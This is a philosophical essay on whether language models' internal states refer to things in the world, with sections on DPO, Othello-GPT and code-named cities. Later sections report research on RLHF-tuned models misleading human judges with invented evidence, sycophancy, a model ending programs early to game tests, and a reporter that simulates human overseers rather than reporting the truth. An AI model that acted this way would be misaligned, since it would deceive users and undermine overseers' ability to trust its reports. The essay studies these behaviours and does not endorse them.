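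So the argument needs a stage of training in which false answers did worse because they were false. Next-token prediction doesn't obviously qualify, because it also rewards a model for predicting mistakes in the text. Preference tuning for accuracy is more promising, because a judge can reject a wrong answer even when it is fluent and typical of the training text.

### The capital of Australia

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a toy case. Developers take a model that has gone through pre-training and instruction tuning, and ask judges to compare pairs of its answers purely by how much truth and falsehood they contain. They then train the model on the judges' choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, the loss is

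$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{\mathrm{ref}_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{\mathrm{ref}_l}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability the model currently gives to the answer the judge preferred, and $p_l$ is the probability it gives to the answer the judge rejected. The starting model's probabilities for the same two answers, $\mathrm{ref}_w$ and $\mathrm{ref}_l$, stay fixed. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much the loss falls for a given departure from the starting model.

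Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia. The starting model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.6, the judge prefers "Canberra", and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before any training, both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Now suppose training moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. "Canberra" has become twice as probable as it was and "Sydney" a third as probable, which gives

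$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(0.5\left[\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{3}\right]\right) = -\log \sigma(0.896) \approx -\log 0.710 \approx 0.342.$$

The training procedure works out how each weight in the network affects the gap between the two answers, and adjusts the weight to widen the gap in favour of "Canberra". The starting model might have one internal state that tends to occur with seats of government and makes "Canberra" more likely, and another that tends to occur with cities people often mention in connection with Australia and makes "Sydney" more likely. The adjustments would then tend to make the model rely more on the first state and less on the second.

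A single pair doesn't show what the training favoured, because Canberra is also the smaller city. Training on Ankara and Istanbul, or Ottawa and Toronto, would also reward a preference for smaller cities, but training on London and Birmingham would penalize it. Over enough questions, the states that consistently improve the model's answers are the ones that correlate with being the capital. They gain influence over the answers because they carry that information, and teleosemanticists hold that this is how a state acquires the function of carrying it.

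The formula contains no term for Australia, so facts about the country affect training only through the judge's labels. If the judge had mistakenly preferred "Sydney", the same procedure would have favored that answer, and a move to 0.2 for "Canberra" and 0.8 for "Sydney" would have cut the loss from 0.693 to about 0.478. Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the judges in the toy case choose by which answer is true, but real judges have to go by what they believe. This has led to the objection that fine-tuning targets human beliefs and not the facts.

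### Wrong answers and lucky weights

After this training, the model still answers "Sydney" one time in five. On the teleosemantic view, its states can refer despite these errors. If a state whose function is to track capitals occurs in response to Sydney, it misrepresents Sydney as a capital, which it could hardly do without representing capitals. If a government moves its capital after the training ends, the model may get that country's capital wrong every time, but its states will still be about the same things.

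A state can refer even if it is wrong most of the time. An animal's predator detector can give many false alarms for every real predator, because running for cover unnecessarily harms the animal much less than missing a leopard. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that systematic error of this kind can be a sensible trade-off. For a state to refer, carrying the information must have made enough difference in the past for selection or training to keep the state. A model's score on a test of factual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its states refer.

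A perfect score wouldn't prove that they do, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose weights match a trained model's exactly by chance. It would answer every question the same way, but nothing in its past makes some of those answers successes and others failures, so they conclude that its states represent nothing. In a variant they call Lucky Pre-Training, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to end up with the weights of one that has also been post-trained. Any states that refer in the post-trained model because of preference tuning don't refer in the lucky one.

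In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) thinks consequences like this are absurd. Søgaard's example is a pre-trained model whose weights don't change during fine-tuning because the model was already optimal. The fine-tuned model would then refer and a copy that skipped fine-tuning wouldn't, although the two files are identical. Since people constantly copy and back up models, some copies would have reference and others wouldn't, depending on their copying history.

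Copying seems to be the smaller problem. A copy has its weights because of the original's training, much as a child's heart owes its function to earlier hearts. A model that training leaves unchanged is harder to explain. The Canberra example couldn't produce one, because every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and training pushes the answers' probabilities further apart, even if the model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99. But some forms of reinforcement learning do leave a model unchanged when all its sampled answers earn the same reward.

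One could reply that the training still selected the model's states in that case, since it would have changed them if they had done worse. Natural selection also keeps hearts roughly as they are by eliminating worse ones. Without a reply like this, Coelho Mollo and Millière have to accept that two identical files can differ in reference. This may not bother anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth example, where speakers with the same beliefs refer to different liquids.

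### Cameras and robot bodies

If reference depends on what training selected, a model can refer without a camera or a body, and having one doesn't guarantee that it refers. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture and caption in a batch into a vector, and training adjusts the weights so that a picture's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of the other captions.

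CLIP's training connects words with pictures, which is a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding, but it rewards only matching pictures with their captions. If someone captioned a photograph of a wolf "my dog", the training rewarded CLIP for matching the two. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that models like CLIP don't achieve referential grounding. In a 2025 revision they said, more cautiously, that it was doubtful whether such a model could achieve it through its pre-training.

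Preference tuning also rewards a model for matching a judge's mistake, so it differs from training on captions less than it seems to. The difference is that the judges in the toy case chose answers for their truth, whereas people write captions for many reasons. That difference lies in the people who supplied the labels, and one couldn't discover it by examining the training procedure.

SayCan, for example, connected a language model to a robot body. When someone says "bring me an apple", the language model breaks the request into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and a separate control system moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot brought the apple, so connecting it to the robot did not change what its states represent.

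A body does matter if success in using it shapes the model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment with an agent in a 3D virtual environment. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". It then earned a reward for successfully following instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's representation of the word refers, though only to things in the virtual world. In their 2026 blog post, they add newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these on images, language and records of movement together, so some states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

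### What pre-training might do by itself

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text is sometimes enough for reference. The most plausible cases are texts, such as records of board games, that a model can't predict well without keeping track of something other than words. In Othello, for example, players take turns placing discs on a board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Whether a move is legal depends on the arrangement of discs, which depends on all the earlier moves.

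Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied this in *Emergent World Representations* (2023) using Othello-GPT, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it to predict the next token in lists of Othello moves, with a token for each square where a player can place a disc. They didn't show it the board or tell it the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost every time.

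To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained *probes*, small separate classifiers that use the model's internal activations to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The probes mostly succeeded. This showed that the activations contained the information, but the model might not have been using it.

So the researchers also altered the model's activations partway through its computation until the probe classified a particular disc as having the opposite colour. They left the list of moves unchanged. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This happened even with arrangements that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the model can't just have been recalling similar games.

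The interventions are good evidence that the model uses these states as information about the board. The states also seem to have the right history, since tracking the board reduced prediction errors and training kept what reduced them. The model's proximate function of predicting tokens would then have produced a further function of tracking the board position.

The model's states may not represent the game the way people describe it. In a follow-up, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model codes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's states have content that doesn't match human concepts, and this is a mild example.

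It is also unclear whether the board counts as part of the world. A program generated most of the games that Li and colleagues used, so those games had no physical board for the states to be about. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that a game has a small world of its own, with pieces and positions that aren't parts of language, though they expected some readers to resist this.

The argument is harder to extend to "lead", because Othello records are unusually reliable. Every move in them is legal, so a model that gets the board wrong will predict the record badly. Ordinary text contains mistakes, fiction and sarcasm, and a model has to predict those too. Søgaard thinks there is a more general pressure towards meaning, because models can't memorize most of their training text and need some other way to guess the missing words in sonnets and physics textbooks. This is plausible for well-established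 physics, but less so where many writers share a mistake, as some presumably do about the capital of Australia.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have changed the balance between their arguments over time. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, posted in April 2023, they made the claim for "certain LLMs, particularly those fine-tuned" with human feedback. In that version they also suggested that a prompt could give a model a function involving the world without changing its weights, if the prompt included a few worked examples and implied that the next answer should be true. In their June 2025 revision, they set out the "argument from post-training" with the DPO example and named only preference tuning and pre-training as potential sources of reference. In the abstract of the final version, published on 27 February 2026, they argue that language models in general can meet both conditions,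 and no longer single out fine-tuned models.

### Is fine-tuning too small a change?

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states represent things. Pre-training usually takes most of the time, computing power and money, and Grindrod credits it with most of what makes these models impressive. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-3 (2020) did better on a range of language tasks than earlier fine-tuned models. People began to ask whether these models' states mean anything because the models performed well, so it would be strange if the answer depended on a procedure that contributes little to that performance. Grindrod doesn't claim that reference requires good performance.

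Grindrod also doubts that pre-training could supply the missing function. A model could presumably learn to predict text very well, and write more of it, in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't stand for anything, so good prediction doesn't require a connection with the world. If pre-training can't supply the function and fine-tuning is too marginal to do so, then the states of language models don't represent anything in the way that mental states do.

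Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning is a separate question from how impressive the system is. Many simple animals have states that represent things, and a complex system could produce impressive results without such states. Fine-tuning might barely improve a model's answers and still introduce a new standard of correctness for them. This reply seems right. Similarly, whether a painting is a Vermeer depends on who painted it, even though its quality may be what makes people wonder.

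The reply commits them to taking some very simple cases seriously. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks what distinguishes a language model from a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune these controllers until their internal states guide behaviour successfully. Grindrod notes that, for Millikan, a system represents only if it performs its function by means of states that map onto states of the world. An oven controller's reading arguably does map onto the temperature. Someone who already accepts that a frog's visual signal has content may be willing to accept that the controller's reading has content too.

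Grindrod's premise has also become less convincing because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do. But post-training can give a function only to the states it selected, and more fine-tuning doesn't automatically solve this narrower problem. If the judges in the toy case compared only answers about capital cities, we have little reason to think that the model's states concerning lead gained a function from that training. Training on capitals might strengthen some states that are useful for many subjects, such as one that tracks how well attested a claim is. Still, to apply the argument to a given model, we would want to know which subjects the accuracy training covered.

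Grindrod allows that a model's words may have meaning even if its internal states don't, because words can get their meaning by belonging to a language that already exists. One of the accounts Grindrod applies comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer of the name first-hand, from the consumers, who pick the name up. A model can't be a producer, but on this account it can still use the name meaningfully. For words like "Canberra", this is close to Koch's view that models inherit reference, and it makes the dispute about post-training mostly about the model's internal states.

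### Does grounding have to start with direct contact?

Harnad (2023) raises an objection that no amount of accuracy training on text would meet. In *Vector Grounding?*, a blog post commenting on the abstract of the 2023 preprint, he agrees that people learn most words through other words. He and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But those 1,000 need direct grounding, or the learner is like someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. "Apples" is directly grounded for you if you can recognize apples and do things with them. A model that only processes text can't ground any word this way, so it has no grounded words through which to learn the rest.

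Blind people know a lot about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad argues that they can understand what they hear because they have enough direct experience of their own to ground their words. One could say the same about uranium, since someone who has never seen any has probably handled other metals. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model depends completely on other people's contact with the world, and that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

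Harnad's point about dictionaries shows that contact with the world is needed at some point, but it doesn't clearly show that every system that uses the words needs contact of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people supplied that contact when they dealt with uranium and wrote about it. They call the resulting states in a model *non-basic* representations, meaning that their content depends on other representations that already had content.

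In explaining how a model's states came to represent Canberra, we can appeal to judges who already know what "Canberra" means and prefer true answers to false ones. That appeal would be circular in a theory of how meaning first arose, but people already meant things by their words before language models existed.

Some of the disagreement is about what grounding is supposed to explain. Harnad asks what would make words mean something *to* the model, and says he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" is. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states are about anything independently of how readers interpret them, and they don't claim that a model with such states understands what it writes. So one could consistently hold that a text-only model doesn't understand the word "apple" and that some of its states are about apples.

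They would still disagree about whether a system that has never been able to recognize an apple can have states that are about apples. They might disagree less about a robot. Harnad thinks a language model would have a chance of grounding its words if it were also an autonomous robot that could learn to recognize and handle enough of the things those words name. If success in handling apples shaped the robot's internal states, those states could also meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions.

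## Working out what the training rewarded: facts, raters' beliefs or approval

In the toy case about capital cities, Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the judges prefer whichever answer is true. Real raters can only go by what they believe, and sometimes they prefer an answer just because they like it. Usually the true answer is also the one they believe and like. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will, other things being equal, like the answer "Canberra" better than "Sydney".

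Suppose preference tuning strengthened an internal state that makes a model more likely to give an answer. The state tends to be active when the answer is true, but also when raters would believe it and when they would like it, so it carries information about all three. To conclude from the argument from selection that the state is about the facts, we need a reason to prefer that description to the other two.

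### The same problem in frogs

Philosophers call this the problem of *indeterminate content*, and their usual example is the frog. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly flies, and flies were food. The evolutionary record therefore fits equally well with the claim that selection favoured the frog's signal for tracking flies, for tracking food, or for tracking small dark moving things. Ostertag's complaint about "water" was similar, since everyone who was ever in contact with H₂O was also in contact with oxygen.

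What counts as a mistake depends on how we describe the function of the model's internal state. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the model says "Sydney". The state has misrepresented Sydney if its function is to track capitals, but it is accurate if its function is to track what raters believe.

In the frog's case, being food and being small and dark are properties of the same fly, whereas in the language model's case, truth, belief and approval are links in a causal chain. People believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is, and raters pick that answer because they believe it. Light similarly comes between the fly and the frog's signal, but hardly anyone concludes that the signal is about light. A theory of content needs a principled way to decide which link in the chain a signal or an answer is about.

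### What Millikan, Neander and Shea would look for

Millikan works out what a state means by looking at whatever uses it. A frog's prey-catching system can do what it did for earlier frogs only if food is there, so the signal it uses means food. In a language model, the later layers use the state to compose an answer. Earlier answers were reinforced because raters picked them, and a rater has to believe or like an answer to pick it, but the answer needn't be true. Truth does matter if we count the people who rely on the answers as users of the state, since a traveller looking for the Australian parliament needs a true answer. But during preference tuning, what happens to travellers has no effect on the weights unless a rater hears about it.

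Neander asks what the system that produces a state can respond to. She ruled out "food" as the content of the frog's state because frogs can't distinguish nutritious things from other small dark ones. For a language model, the question is whether it could distinguish a true claim from one that people merely believe. If everyone who wrote about a subject made the same mistake, a model trained on their text couldn't, and training couldn't have selected an ability the model didn't have. But if forums give Sydney as Australia's capital and encyclopedias give Canberra, the model could learn which kind of text is more reliable, so "true" remains a candidate for what training rewarded. Neander's test can therefore give different results for different subjects.

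A third philosopher, Nicholas Shea, starts from *task functions* in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). These are roughly the outcomes that a system produces reliably and that feedback has stabilized in the past. For Shea, a state represents the condition that explains how the system achieved those outcomes, provided the explanation doesn't depend on the state's correlation with something else. Tracking small dark things helped frogs only because those things were food, which suggests that the frog's state represents food. Similarly, a model was rewarded for tracking the truth only because raters believed the truth, so its state seems to represent what raters believe. Where raters pick the longer or friendlier answer against their own better judgement, the same reasoning suggests that the state represents what they approve of.

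So Millikan's and Shea's accounts favour something other than the facts by default, and Neander's favours the facts only sometimes. All three developed their views mainly for animals and people, so such theories may not suit language models. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) looks for an alternative to functions that a system gets from its causal history. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that the best theory for neural networks may differ substantially from the mainstream theories they used. But a replacement would have to explain how a state could be wrong, and being wrong about the capital would still be a different error from being wrong about what raters think.

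### The argument that fine-tuned models represent beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses teleosemantics to challenge the claim that language models represent the world. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the theory's requirement of a selection history, and that philosophers haven't examined this problem closely enough. It concludes that the activation vectors of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning "redirects representation toward human beliefs", which reach the model through text and people's annotations of its outputs.

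The part about fine-tuning fits how preference tuning works, because only the judge's label affects the weights, whether the belief behind it is true or false.

Cojocariu makes a related objection by comparing the model with the frog. A frog that snaps at shadows and pellets goes hungry whatever anybody believes about them, but a model that gives a false answer is still rewarded if the rater accepts it. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters, and so isn't the kind of history that made teleosemantics plausible.

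*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) proposes a consensus theory of truth for language models, partly because human feedback shapes them. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the inferences that a community's norms allow instead of by representation. On this theory, a model that repeats a mistake everyone shares has said something true. Consensus may be a fair description of what the training rewards, but it is an awkward theory of truth for someone who has to act on the answer. If the raters and the model agree that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead when it contains 0.32 mg, anyone who relies on their answer will overestimate the lead tenfold.

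The ICML paper also argues that a system can have some kinds of competence about the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world. On that view, a model could understand chemistry even if its states represent human beliefs.

### Ruyant: models of appropriate text

Ruyant (2026), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model as a *model* in the same sense as a city map or a physicist's description of a pendulum. People use such models to learn about something else, the target, and Ruyant considers several ways of deciding what a language model's target is.

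One possibility is that a language model represents whatever is similar to it in structure. Ruyant thinks a fine-tuned model resembles at best a mixture of rules, habits, design aims, facts and anecdotes. Natural language is the obvious candidate, but a model that can list the planets will also report that astronomers excluded Pluto in 2006 and offer a mnemonic for the rest, and none of that belongs to the structure of English. Fine-tuning then makes the model less like language in general and more like a helpful assistant.

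Another is what users take the model to represent. If someone types "Venus is a" and the model adds "planet", the user will probably take the output to be about a kind of astronomical object. But users can be wrong about what a representation is for. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Ruyant thinks that people who read a model's output as directly describing the world make the same kind of mistake.

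That leaves norms of use, which a model's makers can establish. Developers filter the training text, removing insults and text that scores as low quality compared with trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then tune the model on predictions of how people would rate its answers. Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" language that their makers have constructed. The output "planet" stands for the English word, which may in turn stand for planets. Someone who chats with such a system takes part in a kind of fiction, although the text can have real effects once somebody adopts it as their own.

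Ruyant notes that this claim is compatible with the view, held by externalists such as Koch, that the words in the output are meaningful in themselves. The claim is also about the whole model as something people use, like a map, which can represent Lisbon without having any internal states. The argument from selection is instead about particular states inside the model.

The argument from selection depends on how the developer defines "appropriate". Whether an answer about lead belongs to the class of appropriate answers depends on lead if the answer must agree with the assay, but on the raters if their approval is enough. We can't tell from Ruyant's account which definition a given company used, and the only way to find out is to look at the training.

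### The best answer for facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that when training selects states for producing more accurate answers, success depends on how the world is. Someone might object that success really depends on the raters. The best reply open to them starts from how children learn. A child learns the word "dog" partly by saying it and seeing whether adults smile or correct her. The adults can respond only to what they believe, so they would also smile if she said "dog" when looking at a distant sheep that they mistook for a dog. Nobody concludes that her word means "thing my parents believe to be a dog". Most of us learned about uranium from other people, so if learning from others' judgements always produced states about those judgements, hardly any of us would have thoughts about uranium itself.

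The comparison is imperfect because dogs also lick the child and knock her over, which gives her evidence that doesn't come through her parents. But most people have no such direct evidence about uranium or the capital of Australia.

Second, a model that tracks raters' beliefs presumably still needs states about the subject. The easiest way to predict what raters believe about capitals may be to get the capitals right and then adjust for well-known mistakes. Similarly, a student who writes what the examiner wants to read about Napoleon is still writing about Napoleon. If so, some of the model's states track the facts, others track the raters, and its answer depends on both.

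This reply works better for reference than for accuracy. If a state tracks what raters believe about lead, lead is still part of its content, because the beliefs are about lead. But a popular falsehood about lead no longer counts as an error, and an overseer has more reason to worry about that than about whether the word refers.

### A thousand comparisons

What the training favoured depends on the cases where raters were wrong. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer, and a false belief they share leads them to prefer the false answer in 100 pairs. A model that always favours the truth will agree with the raters on 900 pairs, and one that always favours what raters believe will agree on all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement with the raters will favour the second model.

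Suppose the developer then checks some of those 100 against records, such as instrument readings, and reverses their labels. After $k$ corrections, the truth-tracking model matches $900 + k$ labels and the belief-tracking model matches $1000 - k$.

| Labels corrected from records | Matches for truth | Matches for belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 925 | 975 |
| 50 | 950 | 950 |
| 75 | 975 | 925 |
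| 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

With more than 50 corrections, the training favors the truth. This assumes that every comparison counts equally. If the developer used each corrected comparison three times in training, 25 corrections would be enough for a tie.

If the raters had been right about everything, both models would have matched all 1,000 labels, and the training would have given no reason to prefer one description over the other. Training with perfectly informed raters therefore does less to settle the content of the state than training with raters whose mistakes are then corrected.

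A third model could do better than both. Suppose the corrected labels are all about chemistry and the uncorrected ones are all about history. A model that goes by the facts in chemistry and by popular belief in history would match all 1,000 labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have "alien" contents that don't line up with human concepts, and "true if chemistry, popular if history" would be a fairly mild example. The developer can make this strategy useless by choosing at random which labels to check, so that nothing about a question indicates whether its label was checked against a record.

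Random mistakes by raters don't favour a model that tracks their beliefs over one that tracks the truth. Suppose the raters have no false beliefs but click the wrong button on 100 of the 1,000 comparisons. The truth-tracking model again matches 900 labels, but now the belief-tracking model also matches only 900, because the wrong clicks don't reflect anyone's beliefs. A model could match more only by memorizing those clicks, which wouldn't help it with new questions. Among similar questions, about nine labels in ten still favour the true answer, so training rewards true answers overall. When raters share a false belief about a subject, however, every label on it favours the false answer.

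The two kinds of mistake also need different remedies. If three raters judge each comparison and each independently slips one time in ten, the majority will be wrong on only about 28 comparisons in 1,000. But if all three share a false belief, the majority will still be wrong on every comparison that depends on that belief.

### What preference tuning has rewarded in practice

In this example the model's answers don't change the raters' beliefs. But an answer can also persuade a rater, so training can reward a model for creating false beliefs as well as for matching them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to tune models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and compared the judgements with the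 known answers.

Tuning made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent on the reading questions and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on the programs. The tuned models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought to try.

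These models were far smaller than today's best ones and the judges were short of time, so the percentages can't be used to predict how a current product would perform. But the study does show that an ordinary version of preference tuning can reward persuasion without any gain in accuracy. In terms of the 1,000 comparisons, training had raised the count above 100. The study tells us little about reference, because a made-up quotation from a character in a story is still about that character.

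*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, tested the preference model that scored answers during Claude 2's training. When a user's question stated a misconception, the preference model scored an answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

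Raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user can become a strong one in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) showed that whether tuning increases agreement depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward among the starting model's answers. Agreement increases if the answers that agree with the user tend to get a higher reward.

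The simplest case has one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the agreeing answer's reward is higher by $\delta$, the standard RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by

$$e^{\delta/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. In the usual model of such choices, this corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.5. If the starting model agrees 40 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the tuned model will agree about 64 per cent of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it will agree about 99 per cent of the time. Tuning looks for the higher reward and doesn't try to reproduce the proportions in which raters chose.

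Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the two-answer case, the penalty would be 0.5. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

People sometimes approve of an answer when no fact is in dispute. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The 1,604 participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic responses as better in quality. A developer can't easily correct such ratings by checking records, because no record shows whether someone was right to lie to a friend.

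Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that feedback from preference judgements should improve conversational fit before it improves answerability. The experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this prediction well. But preference tuning does reward the truth when raters know the subject or can look up the answer, because they then reject false answers. The labels in those comparisons are as good as the raters' knowledge.

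### Replacing the rater with a test

Verifiable rewards, such as unit test results, remove one source of ambiguity because they don't depend on a rater's beliefs or approval. But they introduce another, because a model can pass the check without doing the task.

Suppose a developer trains a language model to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and tests the program on three lists with no repeated numbers. A program that sorts the list but drops duplicates will pass all three tests. Training will then reinforce whatever states in the model helped produce that program, just as it would for a correct one. The faulty program would fail if the tests also included the list 3, 1, 3.

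Gaps like this can be common. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues gave a popular set of programming problems about 80 times as many tests, and the models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 per cent. The study measured finished models, but training on the original tests would have rewarded many of the same faulty programs.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case during training at OpenAI. A model learned to end a program early, before all the tests had run. The system counted this as a pass, so the model got the reward whether or not the code worked.

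Repeating a check can expose a slip, but not a gap in an incomplete test or a false belief that raters share. An incomplete test still passes the correct program along with the faulty one, though, whereas raters who share a false belief prefer the false answer to the true one.

| What supplies the reward | A correct answer | A tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who share a false belief | Loses | Wins |
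| Raters who sometimes slip | Usually wins | Occasionally wins |
| A test with gaps | Passes | Also passes |
| A test with a wrong stored answer | Fails | Passes if it matches |
| A proof checker | Passes | Fails |

A tie can still do harm, because the faulty program may be easier for the model to produce. But a developer who adds tests only has to remove ties, while one who corrects raters has to outweigh labels that favour the false answer. In the last row, the proof checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement it receives, and someone may have mistranslated the original problem into that statement.

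Verifiable rewards apply most easily to mathematics and code, so the functions they give to a model's states mostly concern numbers and programs. For a word like "lead", the check would have to compare the model's answer with a stored figure. The reward would depend on the metal if the figure came from a spectrometer, but on an annotator's belief if the annotator typed it in from memory, even though the comparison is automatic.

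### The human simulator

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the same ambiguity from an overseer's point of view. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera, the camera would still show a diamond, even though the system's internal states might contain the information that it was gone.

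To get at that information, the developers train a *reporter*, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal states. They train it on cases where people can tell the right answer. Two kinds of reporter would answer all of those cases correctly. A *direct translator* reads from the internal states whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude and gives that answer.

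As long as the people are right, the two reporters give the same answer to every question, as the two models do in the comparisons where raters made no mistakes. The reporters give different answers when the thief puts up the picture, because the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

More training examples of the same kind would not help, since both reporters would get them right too. The developers could give the labellers better instruments, so that they could tell they were looking at a picture. But a reporter could then simulate people with better instruments, and it would still fail wherever those instruments did. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also worried that the simulator might be easier to learn. As the guarding system becomes more complicated, its internal states could become harder to translate, while people would be no harder to predict.

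The same labels could have produced either reporter, and both would have the same record of success. Someone who accepts teleosemantics might say that both have the function of reporting on the diamond, because the developers rewarded correct answers about it, but the vault's owner still wouldn't know which reporter she had.

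## When fine-tuning gives a word a new referent

People used the word "lead" long before anyone trained a language model, so it is hard to say what fine-tuning adds to its reference. A label that never appeared in the pre-training text is a simpler case, because anything that connects the model's use of it to a particular thing must have come after pre-training.

### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five real cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names made of "City" and a random number, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on about 5,000 examples per city. In one example, the question was the distance between City 50337 and Sydney, and the answer was 16,900 km. Others gave compass directions. None of the examples identified the code-named city or included anything about its country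 or food.

The researchers compared each hidden city only with known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that nearby places wouldn't reveal the answer. They also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had memorized in pre-training.

Afterwards the researchers asked the model which city City 50337 was, with no training examples in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. Ten fine-tuned models, each with its own set of code names, gave the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. When asked to choose a common food there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. GPT-4 did better. A model that hadn't been fine-tuned essentially failed when given up to 200 examples in its prompt instead.

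Distances to known cities can identify an unknown one. The distance from Sydney puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A circle around a second known city crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually rules out one of them. So the training data amounted to a description that fits only one place. But the models' own estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, and Brussels is only about 260 km from Paris, so Paris's fame probably helped the models identify it.

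The training may have made "City 50337" refer to Paris, or it may only have taught the model a description that fits Paris. Suppose the researchers had meant to name Paris but pasted in the coordinates of Brussels. If the name refers to whatever city fits the distances, it refers to Brussels, and the training data are accurate apart from the noise. But the name could instead refer to the city the researchers meant, which is Paris, and then the training data are full of mistakes. The fine-tuned model would be the same either way, and would presumably identify the city as Brussels if it did well.

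In the real experiment there was no such slip, so the models' success doesn't show which view is right. On the causal-historical account, though, the explanation is simple. The researchers gave Paris a new name when they paired the number with the city's coordinates, before any training. Fine-tuning then passed the name on to the model, much as a sentence in a logic class passed "Peano" on to Luke. A model that answers "London" has therefore said something false about Paris. This is an easier case than "Marion Starlight", the name GPT-4 invented for itself, because the researchers had already given the word its referent.

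The argument from selection also applies unusually well here, because the training rewarded distances calculated from Paris's coordinates and didn't depend on any rater's opinion about Paris.

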